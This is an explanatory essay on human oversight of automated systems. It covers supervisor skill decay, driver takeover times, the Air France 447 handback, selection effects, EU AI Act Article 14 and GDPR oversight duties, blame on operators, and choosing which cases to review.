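Mitchell and colleagues warn of organisations in which nobody understands the work well enough to oversee it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from 2026, raises a related concern about the European Union's AI Office, which has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. Neither source measures how common such losses are, and the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for the loss of individual skills. An organisation can preserve a skill that most of its employees lose, for example by keeping a small team of specialists who still do the work by hand. But that team has to be large enough, and available quickly enough, to handle the failures it is meant to cover.

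### Whether obsolete skills matter

People give up old skills all the time, usually without harm. Hardly any driver today could start a car with a hand crank. Pilots may not need to navigate by radio beacon if their aircraft has a second, independent navigation computer that takes over when the first one fails. Keeping a skill that nobody will use takes time and money that could go into something more useful.

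This argument works when nobody will have to take over, but not when the case for calling a system safe relies on a person doing so. Suppose a system fails once in 2,000 hours and the supervisor rescues it 90% of the time. An accident then happens once in 20,000 hours. If the supervisor's success rate falls to 50%, accidents happen once in 4,000 hours, five times as often, even though the machine is just as reliable as before. A test of newly trained supervisors would not reveal this decline, so the operator would have to test people who have spent a year or more watching the system.

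However, when supervisors lose skill, the system and supervisor together do not always become less safe. If the system improves so that it fails once in 20,000 hours, accidents happen once in 40,000 hours even if the supervisor takes over successfully only half the time. *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken human oversight. That may well be true, but a reliable enough system can more than make up for the weaker oversight.

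Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic's rate was 28.4% before it introduced AI, and is now 36.5% in examinations with AI and 22.4% in those without. The clinic will find adenomas in more patients than before if it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations. However, Zhou says that Budzyń and colleagues ask whether the trials overstate the gain from AI, because doctors in the comparison groups may have been doing worse than usual after using AI with other patients. Zhou considers this hard to support without examining how each trial worked.

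Another version of the objection is that sufficiently trustworthy AI will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that safety frameworks and regulations still require people to oversee the current ones. As long as those requirements remain, supervisors need some of the old skills, but not necessarily all of them. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact programming syntax to matter less, but finding errors and understanding how a program works to remain important.

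*The oversight paradox* proposes asking whether the human could still do the job without the AI. That standard is too strict for supervisors who can put off the work when the AI fails. An endoscopist can postpone a routine examination, but a pilot in the air has to fly the aircraft until it lands.

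## What happens when control comes back suddenly

A driver on a motorway may be answering messages when the request to take over comes. They then have to work out what is happening as the car gets closer to the problem.

### The stages of a handback

After a handback, a person has to notice the request, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it. The lead time, which runs from the request to the moment when somebody has to act, must cover all of this:

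lead time ≥ t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act)

If the person is still dealing with another request, as Waymo's remote staff were during the San Francisco power cut, the wait uses up lead time too.

The stages can overlap. A driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the reason for the alarm, so adding up separately measured stages may slightly overstate the total time. A driver can also brake hard before finding out why the alarm sounded, which looks like a quick takeover even though the driver has understood very little.

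In driving experiments, the lead time usually ends with the collision that will happen if the driver does nothing. Acting then includes the whole manoeuvre, and braking from motorway speed takes a lot of road. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres every second:

| Lead time | Distance | Latest start for emergency braking | Latest start for moderate braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 181 m | 2.7 s after the request | Already too late |
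| 7 seconds | 253 m | 4.7 s | 1.0 s |
| 10 seconds | 361 m | 7.7 s | 4.0 s |

The last two columns assume that the driver has to stop before a stationary obstacle, braking at 8 m/s² in an emergency and 3 m/s² otherwise. With five seconds' warning, only an emergency stop is short enough, and the driver must begin it in less than three seconds. Steering into the next lane takes less room, but the driver first has to know that the lane is free.

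### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to brake after a five-second warning at 130 km/h would have almost no margin left.

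Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More lead time | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

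The figures for closed eyes and for anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. Looking at a screen delays drivers much less than holding one, probably because they have to put down a phone or tablet before taking the wheel.

People take over more slowly when a warning gives them more lead time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seats first. The longest average takeover time, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A short takeover time may therefore only reflect a dangerous situation, and Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should not necessarily aim for one.

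Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take back control with no emergency ahead, sometimes while reading a newspaper and sometimes while watching the system. The drivers took considerably longer than people in the published experiments on urgent situations, and they were slower and their times varied more when they had been reading. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the typical difference between unhurried and urgent takeovers at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver was doing beforehand.

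The average takeover time reveals little about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to run out of time. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), researchers there wanted system designers to consider the whole range of times. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. About 9% of takeovers would take more than five seconds, 2% more than seven and 0.3% more than ten. If a fleet of cars issued 10,000 requests a day, about 27 drivers a day would need more than ten seconds just to touch the controls.

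This calculation is too pessimistic for short warnings, because drivers hurry when they see danger, but too optimistic for drivers who have fallen asleep, because the average is a poor guide to their response time. Zhang and colleagues note that the published averages exclude drivers who never reacted, and they warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a general standard for warning times.

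### Touching the controls and controlling the car

After taking back control, a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know what is in the next lane. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), measured the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. In a driving simulator, BMW employees travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and that they did not need to watch the road unless it requested a takeover.

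After about a quarter of an hour, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed an accident blocking the lane. At the same moment, the drivers got a warning tone and a dashboard symbol, either five or seven seconds before they would hit the wreck. Another group met the same accident while driving manually, with no warning tone. Gold and colleagues analysed 28 drivers with automation and 13 without:

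| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, after automation | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First steering, after automation | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Acceleration here includes braking and sideways movement. A high peak means a violent manoeuvre that brings the tyres closer to losing their grip.

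The drivers with five seconds reacted sooner than those with seven, but Gold and colleagues judged their responses generally worse. Three of the 15 made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had kept the middle lane empty, so failing to look did not lead to a collision. The difference in peak acceleration between the two warning times could have been due to chance, so the evidence that two extra seconds made the driving smoother is weak.

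The comparison with manual driving is more informative. Drivers coming out of automation with seven seconds' warning still manoeuvred about twice as violently as manual drivers with five, even though they had more time left after their first reaction. This supports the claim that people who have not been doing a task are poorly prepared to resume it. But the manual groups had only five and eight people, and the experiment deliberately created a worst case, so a driver who had occasionally glanced at the road would probably have done better.

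Drivers take much longer to steady the car than to make their first response. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off on a simulated motorway. It switched off every six minutes in one drive, and when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds in another. In both drives, drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds and then a great many. Their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 130 km/h has gone about 1.4 kilometres.

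Drivers looked at the road more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals. But the drivers in the other condition had, by design, just been looking elsewhere, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of predictability from the harm of inattention. It also had no fully manual drive to compare with the steering once it had settled. Merat and colleagues report results for 37 drivers, but excluding the 12 with missing data from the original 46 would leave 34.

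Forty seconds is roughly how long a driver needs before the handback stops affecting the driving. Avoiding a crash can take less time, since Gold and colleagues' drivers were braking or steering within two to four seconds. But a driver who gets past one obstacle after five seconds may still be steering unsteadily when the next one appears.

Later work generally favours longer warnings. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, concluded that earlier requests let drivers respond more safely to conflicts on the road. In a systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang (2025) associates longer lead times with slower but better takeovers. Liang credits both findings to Zhang and colleagues, who measured only how long takeovers took and cited smaller reviews for the evidence on quality. In one of these, Radlmayr and Bengler covered eleven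 studies and considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. In another, Walch and colleagues thought ten seconds seemed adequate but added that the driver's condition and the traffic also mattered.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had more than four minutes from when control returned to them until the impact. The BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, published its final report on the crash in July 2012.

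The captain left the cockpit for his rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC. Two co-pilots remained, one flying and the other monitoring. They were following the flight. They had discussed the weather, and they warned the cabin crew about turbulence, turned 12 degrees to the left, apparently to avoid a storm, and switched on the engine de-icing. At 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

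| Time after disconnection | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The flying pilot says he has the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning soon sounds twice, briefly. |
| 11 s | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 s | The speed on the left display is valid again after 29 seconds. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots. |
| 44 s | The nose has come down to about 6 degrees, and the aircraft is no longer rolling out of control. |
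| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot applies take-off thrust and raises the nose again. |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree. The aircraft then peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 1 min 32 s | The monitoring pilot takes control without announcing it. The flying pilot takes it back almost immediately. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. Seconds later the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
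| 1 min 57 s | Both co-pilots say they have no valid displays. |
| About 2 min 12 s | The flying pilot lowers the nose. The speeds become valid again, and the stall warning restarts. |
| About 3 min 42 s | Both co-pilots move their controls at the same time. The flying pilot tells the other to take over. |
| 4 min 12 s | The ground proximity warnings begin. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. |

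In a stall, air meets the wings at too steep an angle for them to produce enough lift. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose, which is psychologically hard when the aircraft is already falling.

The BEA listed several causes, starting with the inconsistent airspeeds and the autopilot disconnection. The crew then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and they did not connect the lost airspeeds with the right procedure. The monitoring pilot was late to identify the deviation from the flight path, and the flying pilot did not correct it enough. The crew did not recognise that they were approaching a stall, and they never diagnosed it once it began.

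The crew noticed the handback almost immediately and acted at once, but they did not understand the situation, and their later decisions made it worse. A louder alarm or a faster reaction would not have helped. Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulator, where every pilot noticed that the airspeed readings were wrong but nearly all of them came close to a stall.

The BEA's list covers what the crew did and did not do, and it does not include skill decay. Accounts of the accident often go further and treat it as a warning about automation in general. Attributing the crew's errors to a lack of context, practice or time is an interpretation, and these three explanations are not equally well supported.

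The captain lacked context when he came back. The aircraft was already stalled, and he had not seen the climb that led to it. Within seconds the speed readings disappeared and the stall warning stopped, removing two of the clearest clues. The co-pilots had been there throughout, but the autopilot had been flying. They had to work out the aircraft's new state from instruments that had just become unreliable.

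The stall warning may also have misled the co-pilots. It stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall and restarted when the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose. A pilot could have taken the silence as a sign that things were improving. The recorders cannot show whether either co-pilot thought so.

Evidence about practice is more indirect. The monitoring pilot had over 6,500 flying hours, but in the previous six months he had made only nine landings in 204 hours. Before the trip to Rio, he had not landed an A330 for eleven weeks. The captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, but he was out of the cockpit when the airspeed readings became unreliable. The BEA made recommendations on pilot training, so it evidently saw room for improvement. But few recent landings are poor evidence that a pilot has forgotten how to fly by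 hand at high altitude, because he may never have practised it much.

The crew of Flight 447 had little time partly because of their own actions. The aircraft was in steady flight when the autopilot disconnected, and they had 46 seconds before the stall warning became continuous, far more than drivers get in most takeover experiments. A driver approaching a wreck has a lead time that depends on speed and distance, but the crew's nose-up inputs reduced the airspeed that would have given them longer to think. A fixed number of seconds is therefore a poor measure of safety when the person's first action can shorten the time available.

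Another later interpretation emphasises the displays. No message identified the blocked probes as the reason for the disconnection, and one about maximum speed could have suggested that the aircraft was flying too fast. A clear explanation might well have helped the crew to find the right procedure. But the monitoring pilot recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost the speed readings, so the crew lacked more than information about the fault.

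### Why handbacks bring the hard cases

The fault that disconnected the autopilot on Flight 447 also made the aircraft harder to fly by hand. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings were inconsistent, so the pilots could not rely on them either. The flight controls had also changed to a backup mode with fewer automatic protections.

When a system handles every situation it can and returns the rest, the ones people get tend to be harder than average because of a selection effect. The first case a person handles after hours of watching is therefore likely to be difficult.

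Suppose 1% of the situations on a road are hard, and an automated car hands control back to the driver in half of the hard ones but only one in 1,000 of the easy ones. In 100,000 situations, the driver gets 500 hard cases and 99 easy ones, so 83% of the handbacks are hard. Suppose also that the driver mishandles 10% of hard situations and 0.1% of easy ones. If the same driver drove the whole way, they would mishandle about 0.2% of all situations, but they mishandle 8.4% of the handbacks. The failure rate is 42 times as high, even though the driver has lost no skill and is paying full attention.

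The effect can easily be mistaken for fatigue or forgetting. If a company compared its drivers' failures after handbacks with their ordinary driving record, it would conclude that automation had made them much worse. A fair comparison needs people who meet the same hard situation while already in control. Gold and colleagues put the same wreck in front of manual drivers, so selection cannot explain the difference they found.

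In this example, the driver mishandles 50 of the situations the car hands back, compared with 199 if they had driven the whole way. The automated car is safer overall only if it mishandles fewer than 149 of the situations it keeps, which include 500 hard ones as well as the easy ones.

The strength of the selection effect depends on how closely the machine's limits match human ones. Missing lane markings can stop an automated driving system, but a person may be able to follow the road easily. A car may also return control because the driver is leaving the motorway, whether or not the exit is difficult. By contrast, when an insurer's classifier decides the clear claims and passes the doubtful ones to staff, those claims are probably difficult for the staff too.

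None of this covers the hard situations that a system wrongly classifies as easy and so never hands back to a person. Gold and colleagues' experiment also left them out, because its automation always detected when it had reached its limits and gave a warning.

### What quick and expected takeovers show

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), twelve people drove a Tesla on Autopilot on British motorways, with a safety driver beside them. They typically resumed control 3.1 seconds after being asked to, compared with 4.6 seconds for drivers in a simulator. The paper also cites a Google report that the company's professional test drivers responded to automation failures on public roads in an average of 0.84 seconds, based on 272 events.

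Simulator studies may therefore make drivers look slower than they would be on a real road. But the drivers in the Tesla could switch the automation off by braking, turning the wheel or pushing a lever, while those in the simulator had to press a button on a screen. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training for insurance purposes.

These handbacks were simple, which matters more than where they took place. Requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, alternating between switching the automation on and off, so the automation had rarely been driving for more than a minute when drivers had to take over. There was no emergency, and the drivers knew to respond only when it was safe. Even so, the slowest response took 15.4 seconds on the road and 25.8 in the simulator, though some of these drivers may have been waiting for a good moment.

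The study shows that people can transfer control quickly when they expect to and have little to work out. Google's figure suggests that trained people whose job is to watch the road can be faster still. Neither result shows how well somebody would do in an unfamiliar situation after an hour of reading. The experiments measured the noticing and acting parts of the lead-time formula, but made understanding and deciding very easy.

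Flight 447 is one accident, which people studied because it ended so badly, so we cannot use it to estimate how often crews would fail in the same circumstances. Other crews have lost their airspeed readings in flight and landed safely. Airline pilots also routinely take over from the autopilot before landing, but we cannot estimate the failure rate from those takeovers either, because the pilots choose the moment, know the state of the aircraft and have usually done the same thing many times.

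Better evidence would come from suddenly giving people back control in a confusing situation when they do not expect it. This is difficult to do more than once with the same person. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers took over about a second faster the second time, yet 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Some of the published averages therefore describe drivers who had already learned to expect a takeover.

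If each person can be surprised only once, an experiment also needs many people to measure a rare failure. If 30 drivers each face one unexpected handback and all of them cope, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one driver in 1,000 would fail, researchers would need to test about 3,000 drivers and see no failures. That is about two-thirds of all the participants in the 129 studies.

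## Whether a legal duty of human oversight helps

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen require that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

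The case for a legal duty rests on four premises:

- Automated systems make errors, some of them serious.
- A person with enough power and knowledge can catch the serious ones.
- The law can make organisations give that person what they need.
- If a named person is responsible for a decision, someone has to answer for it when it goes wrong.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed, according to Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023).

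In Michigan, human reviewers seem to have stopped many false accusations, although they may simply have handled stronger cases. But nearly half of the accusations they let through were false.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a rule about design. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

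The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet, so nobody can say from experience whether Article 14 works. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

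The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has several exceptions. Under the text adopted in 2016, for example, a contract or the person's consent can permit such a decision. The person can then give their own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

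The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. European data protection authorities try to close it with guidance that requires oversight to be more than a "token gesture", and the British regulator does not count rubber-stamping as human involvement. But Green found that none of the documents calling for meaningful involvement define it precisely.

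The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has since set out its view of real oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It considers oversight meaningful if a person's involvement improves the system's decisions, and effective if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. It adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective supervision. It also expects organisations to allow enough time for review, train overseers on examples of the system's failures, and let them override the system without fear of the consequences. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

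This standard is demanding because it depends on results as well as on what the overseer can do. But the EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation, so an organisation that falls short of the standard has not necessarily broken the law.

### Whether reviewers improve the decisions

Green first objects that people often cannot do the job these policies give them. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. These findings fit the evidence that reviewers miss errors in long runs of correct decisions, and suggest that reviewers may also introduce errors of their own.

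Suppose a system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but also wrongly changes a share w of the correct decisions. The share of wrong decisions after the review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

so the review reduces the number of errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. If a system makes 10,000 decisions and 2% are wrong, a reviewer who corrects half of the errors removes 100 of them. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions, that adds 196. The total rises from 200 to 296. The review could still be worthwhile if the errors it removed were much more serious than the ones it added.

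People do sometimes correct a tool's errors. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores the risk to children. Much of his other evidence comes from experiments in which people predicted outcomes such as reoffending, where even an expert has little information to judge by. A reviewer may do better when an error contradicts something they can easily check.

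The law can require an organisation to give reviewers authority, but the organisation can still discourage them from using it. The EDPS describes how Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups and allowed its advisers to change the result. The advisers had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

The EDPS also reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving them more time and a working override button would not have solved that problem.

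Regulators also have difficulty telling whether reviewers are doing their job. An audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of poor review, just as it is when users approve an AI agent's commands, though some guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the machine is really making the decisions. If a rule expected reviewers to change 10% of the decisions of a system that is right 98% of the time, then out of 1,000 decisions, even a perfect reviewer would have to change 80 correct ones to meet it.

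### Whether oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight can make a flawed system seem safe enough to use. He discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court recognised that the scores might be inaccurate or biased, but relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score serves no purpose unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

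Crootof and colleagues describe a more general mistake, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly, remember that people are good at them, and add a person, but rarely say what that person should do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, slowing the process down and keeping a human job. Someone whose role is to slow down financial trades may do it well without catching any errors, so unless the law defines the role, nobody can tell whether the person has succeeded.

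*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) made a similar criticism, finding that the proposal placed little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities.

Green's cases show officials and courts using human oversight to defend flawed tools, but they do not show what would have happened without it. The Wisconsin court might have banned COMPAS or allowed it with fewer warnings. The objection is strongest where, as in *Loomis*, decision-makers admit they would not accept the system without a human and have no evidence that the human makes it safe.

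Green does not want to remove people and let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that a government agency should first publish a written case for using an algorithm, and that it should not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has approved it. As a model, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. The agency would have to rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, and then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests:

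| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the plan relies on human overseers, the agency must show that they can do the job rather than assume it. Green suggests experiments with ordinary people, then with practitioners, and monitoring once the system is in use. The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment.

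Such a process takes time, and meanwhile people continue to make the decisions with their existing errors and biases. The process is also designed for governments. A private insurer has no electorate to approve its software, although a regulator could demand the same evidence.

Another possible condition is that an algorithm must be significantly better than a human expert before anyone uses it for a high-stakes decision. The reasoning is that complacency does the most harm when a system is reliable enough for people to trust but too unreliable to justify that trust. If an expert is wrong in 5% of cases and the system in 2%, even a reviewer who approves everything gets better results than the expert. If the system is wrong in 8%, the reviewer must catch more than three-eighths of its errors to do better than the expert working alone. An exception might be a tool that offers useful information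 but is so obviously imperfect that nobody is tempted to rely on it.

This condition works best where someone can eventually establish the right answer, as with a medical diagnosis. It is harder to apply to a prison sentence, because people disagree about what a correct sentence would be. A system can also be better than an expert on average but worse for a particular group.

### Who takes the blame

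A duty to appoint an overseer also affects who takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology. Crootof and colleagues add that this also protects the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

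They give the example of the USS John McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in such small type that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The ship turned unexpectedly, and the crew thought they had lost control of it.

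The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. According to ProPublica, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences.

The case fits Elish's idea fairly well, because the design contributed heavily to the collision and the captain took much of the blame. The fit is imperfect because a captain has far more authority than someone who reviews insurance claims, and this captain chose the manual mode himself. The helmsmen were also closer to the controls than he was, and being charged does not establish that he was guilty.

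Operators may also deserve some of the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that this distraction impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's design did not do enough to ensure that she supervised the car. Both she and Uber contributed to the crash, so she was not merely a crumple zone.

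The same problem arises when people review an algorithm's output at a desk. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. It was reasonable to hold the officers responsible because they could have investigated further, but they had not chosen to give the police such an unreliable tool.

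Naming an overseer therefore preserves accountability only if investigators and courts also look at the people who selected the system and set the overseer's working conditions. A duty of oversight does not prevent this. The EDPS wants organisations to respond to failures by examining the whole system, including whether there were too many alerts and the procedures were adequate.

### A hearing, reasons and an appeal

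Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. People accused of fraud may want to know why, tell their side and have someone consider it, even if the decision stays the same. Some European lawyers argue that letting an algorithm alone make an important decision about a person treats that person as an object and violates their dignity. A more modest, practical argument is that a human reviewer can explain a decision and respond to an objection.

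Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data mattered much more, so adding a person may do less for legitimacy than using better data. A decision can also seem legitimate without being fair, and a reassuring official might only make people less likely to challenge a bad one.

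A hearing can also correct errors that a reviewer working alone would miss. MIDAS sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, and charged them with fraud if they failed to answer. Talking to one of them might have revealed within minutes that an employer had entered the wrong dates, which rereading the file would not have shown.

Hearings on request also take less of reviewers' time than checking every decision. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal, which would be 15,000 of the 300,000 denials that ProPublica counted. At an hour each, these appeals would take 15,000 hours, while spending ten minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would take 50,000 hours.

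Green objects that a right to human review after the decision puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm. Many are unaware of the right or lack the means to use it, and the remedy may come late. Even the physician who won his appeal against Cigna had to wait seven months. Appeals can still help, but these problems are a good reason not to rely on them alone.

The defenders' argument does not support nominal supervision either. A doctor who has seen only the codes on a claim cannot explain why a patient did not need a test, and an official who is not allowed to change a decision cannot give anyone a real hearing. Crootof and colleagues warn that such a person may offer only a justification invented afterwards. A reviewer needs information, time and authority to provide reasons and a hearing, even if they rarely find an error.

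### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle several of these disagreements. Researchers can measure whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, and whether organisations give them more time and authority once the law requires it. They could also study Green's claim about legitimacy by comparing how readily similar agencies with and without an oversight rule adopt weak systems. Because Article 14 has been delayed, researchers have until December 2027 to record how overseers perform before the duty starts.

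Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. Some critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself and would oppose the technology even if it never made a mistake. People can also agree on what caused a crash but disagree about how much blame an operator deserves for failing at a job that few people could do well.

Whether hearings justify more wrong decisions is another such question. Suppose an agency can choose between an automated process that is wrong in 2% of cases and a human one that is wrong in 3% but gives everyone a hearing. The human process makes 100 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 people. Researchers can measure that difference, but measuring it doesn't settle whether the hearings justify the additional errors.

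## Designing review to fit human capacity

An organisation that wants effective supervision, whether or not the law requires it, has to fit the work to its reviewers' time. When reviewers receive more decisions than they can check, the organisation can reduce the number of decisions, spend less time on each, hire more reviewers, or leave some decisions unreviewed and limit the harm those can cause.

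Reviewers can safely spend less time on each case only if checking becomes easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that verification "must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." For instance, a reviewer can spot an estimated ticket price at a glance if the screen marks it as an estimate.

The imaginary office with 2,400 cases a day has time to check only 240 of them properly. The other nine in ten will go without a proper check, but the office can choose which cases those are.

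### Choosing which cases to review

The office could divide its cases like this:

| Type of case | Cases a day | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the decision | 80 | 80 |
| Someone can undo it, but the risk is high | 120 | 120 |
| All others | 2,200 | 40, chosen at random |

Suppose that 5% of all cases contain an error, or 120 a day, and that half of these errors are in the 200 cases the office selects. By reviewing those 200, about 8% of all cases, the office could catch up to half of the errors. The 40 random cases contain only about one of the other 60 errors, so reviewing them does little to prevent harm directly. The office reviews them to estimate how many errors its selection rule misses.

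The 200 selected cases cannot show the error rate in the unselected cases, because the office picked them for being unusual. If a software update introduces a new error into routine cases, the error rate among the selected ones may not change. At 40 random cases a day, the office would check 800 over 20 working days. If it found 22 errors, it could estimate the error rate in the unselected cases at just under 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%. A single day's sample is too small, because the true rate could be about 7% even if all 40 cases were correct.

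*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much a machine may do alone: how much harm a wrong action would cause, whether someone can undo it, how soon someone has to act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, since a mistake that people can undo loses them only time and money.

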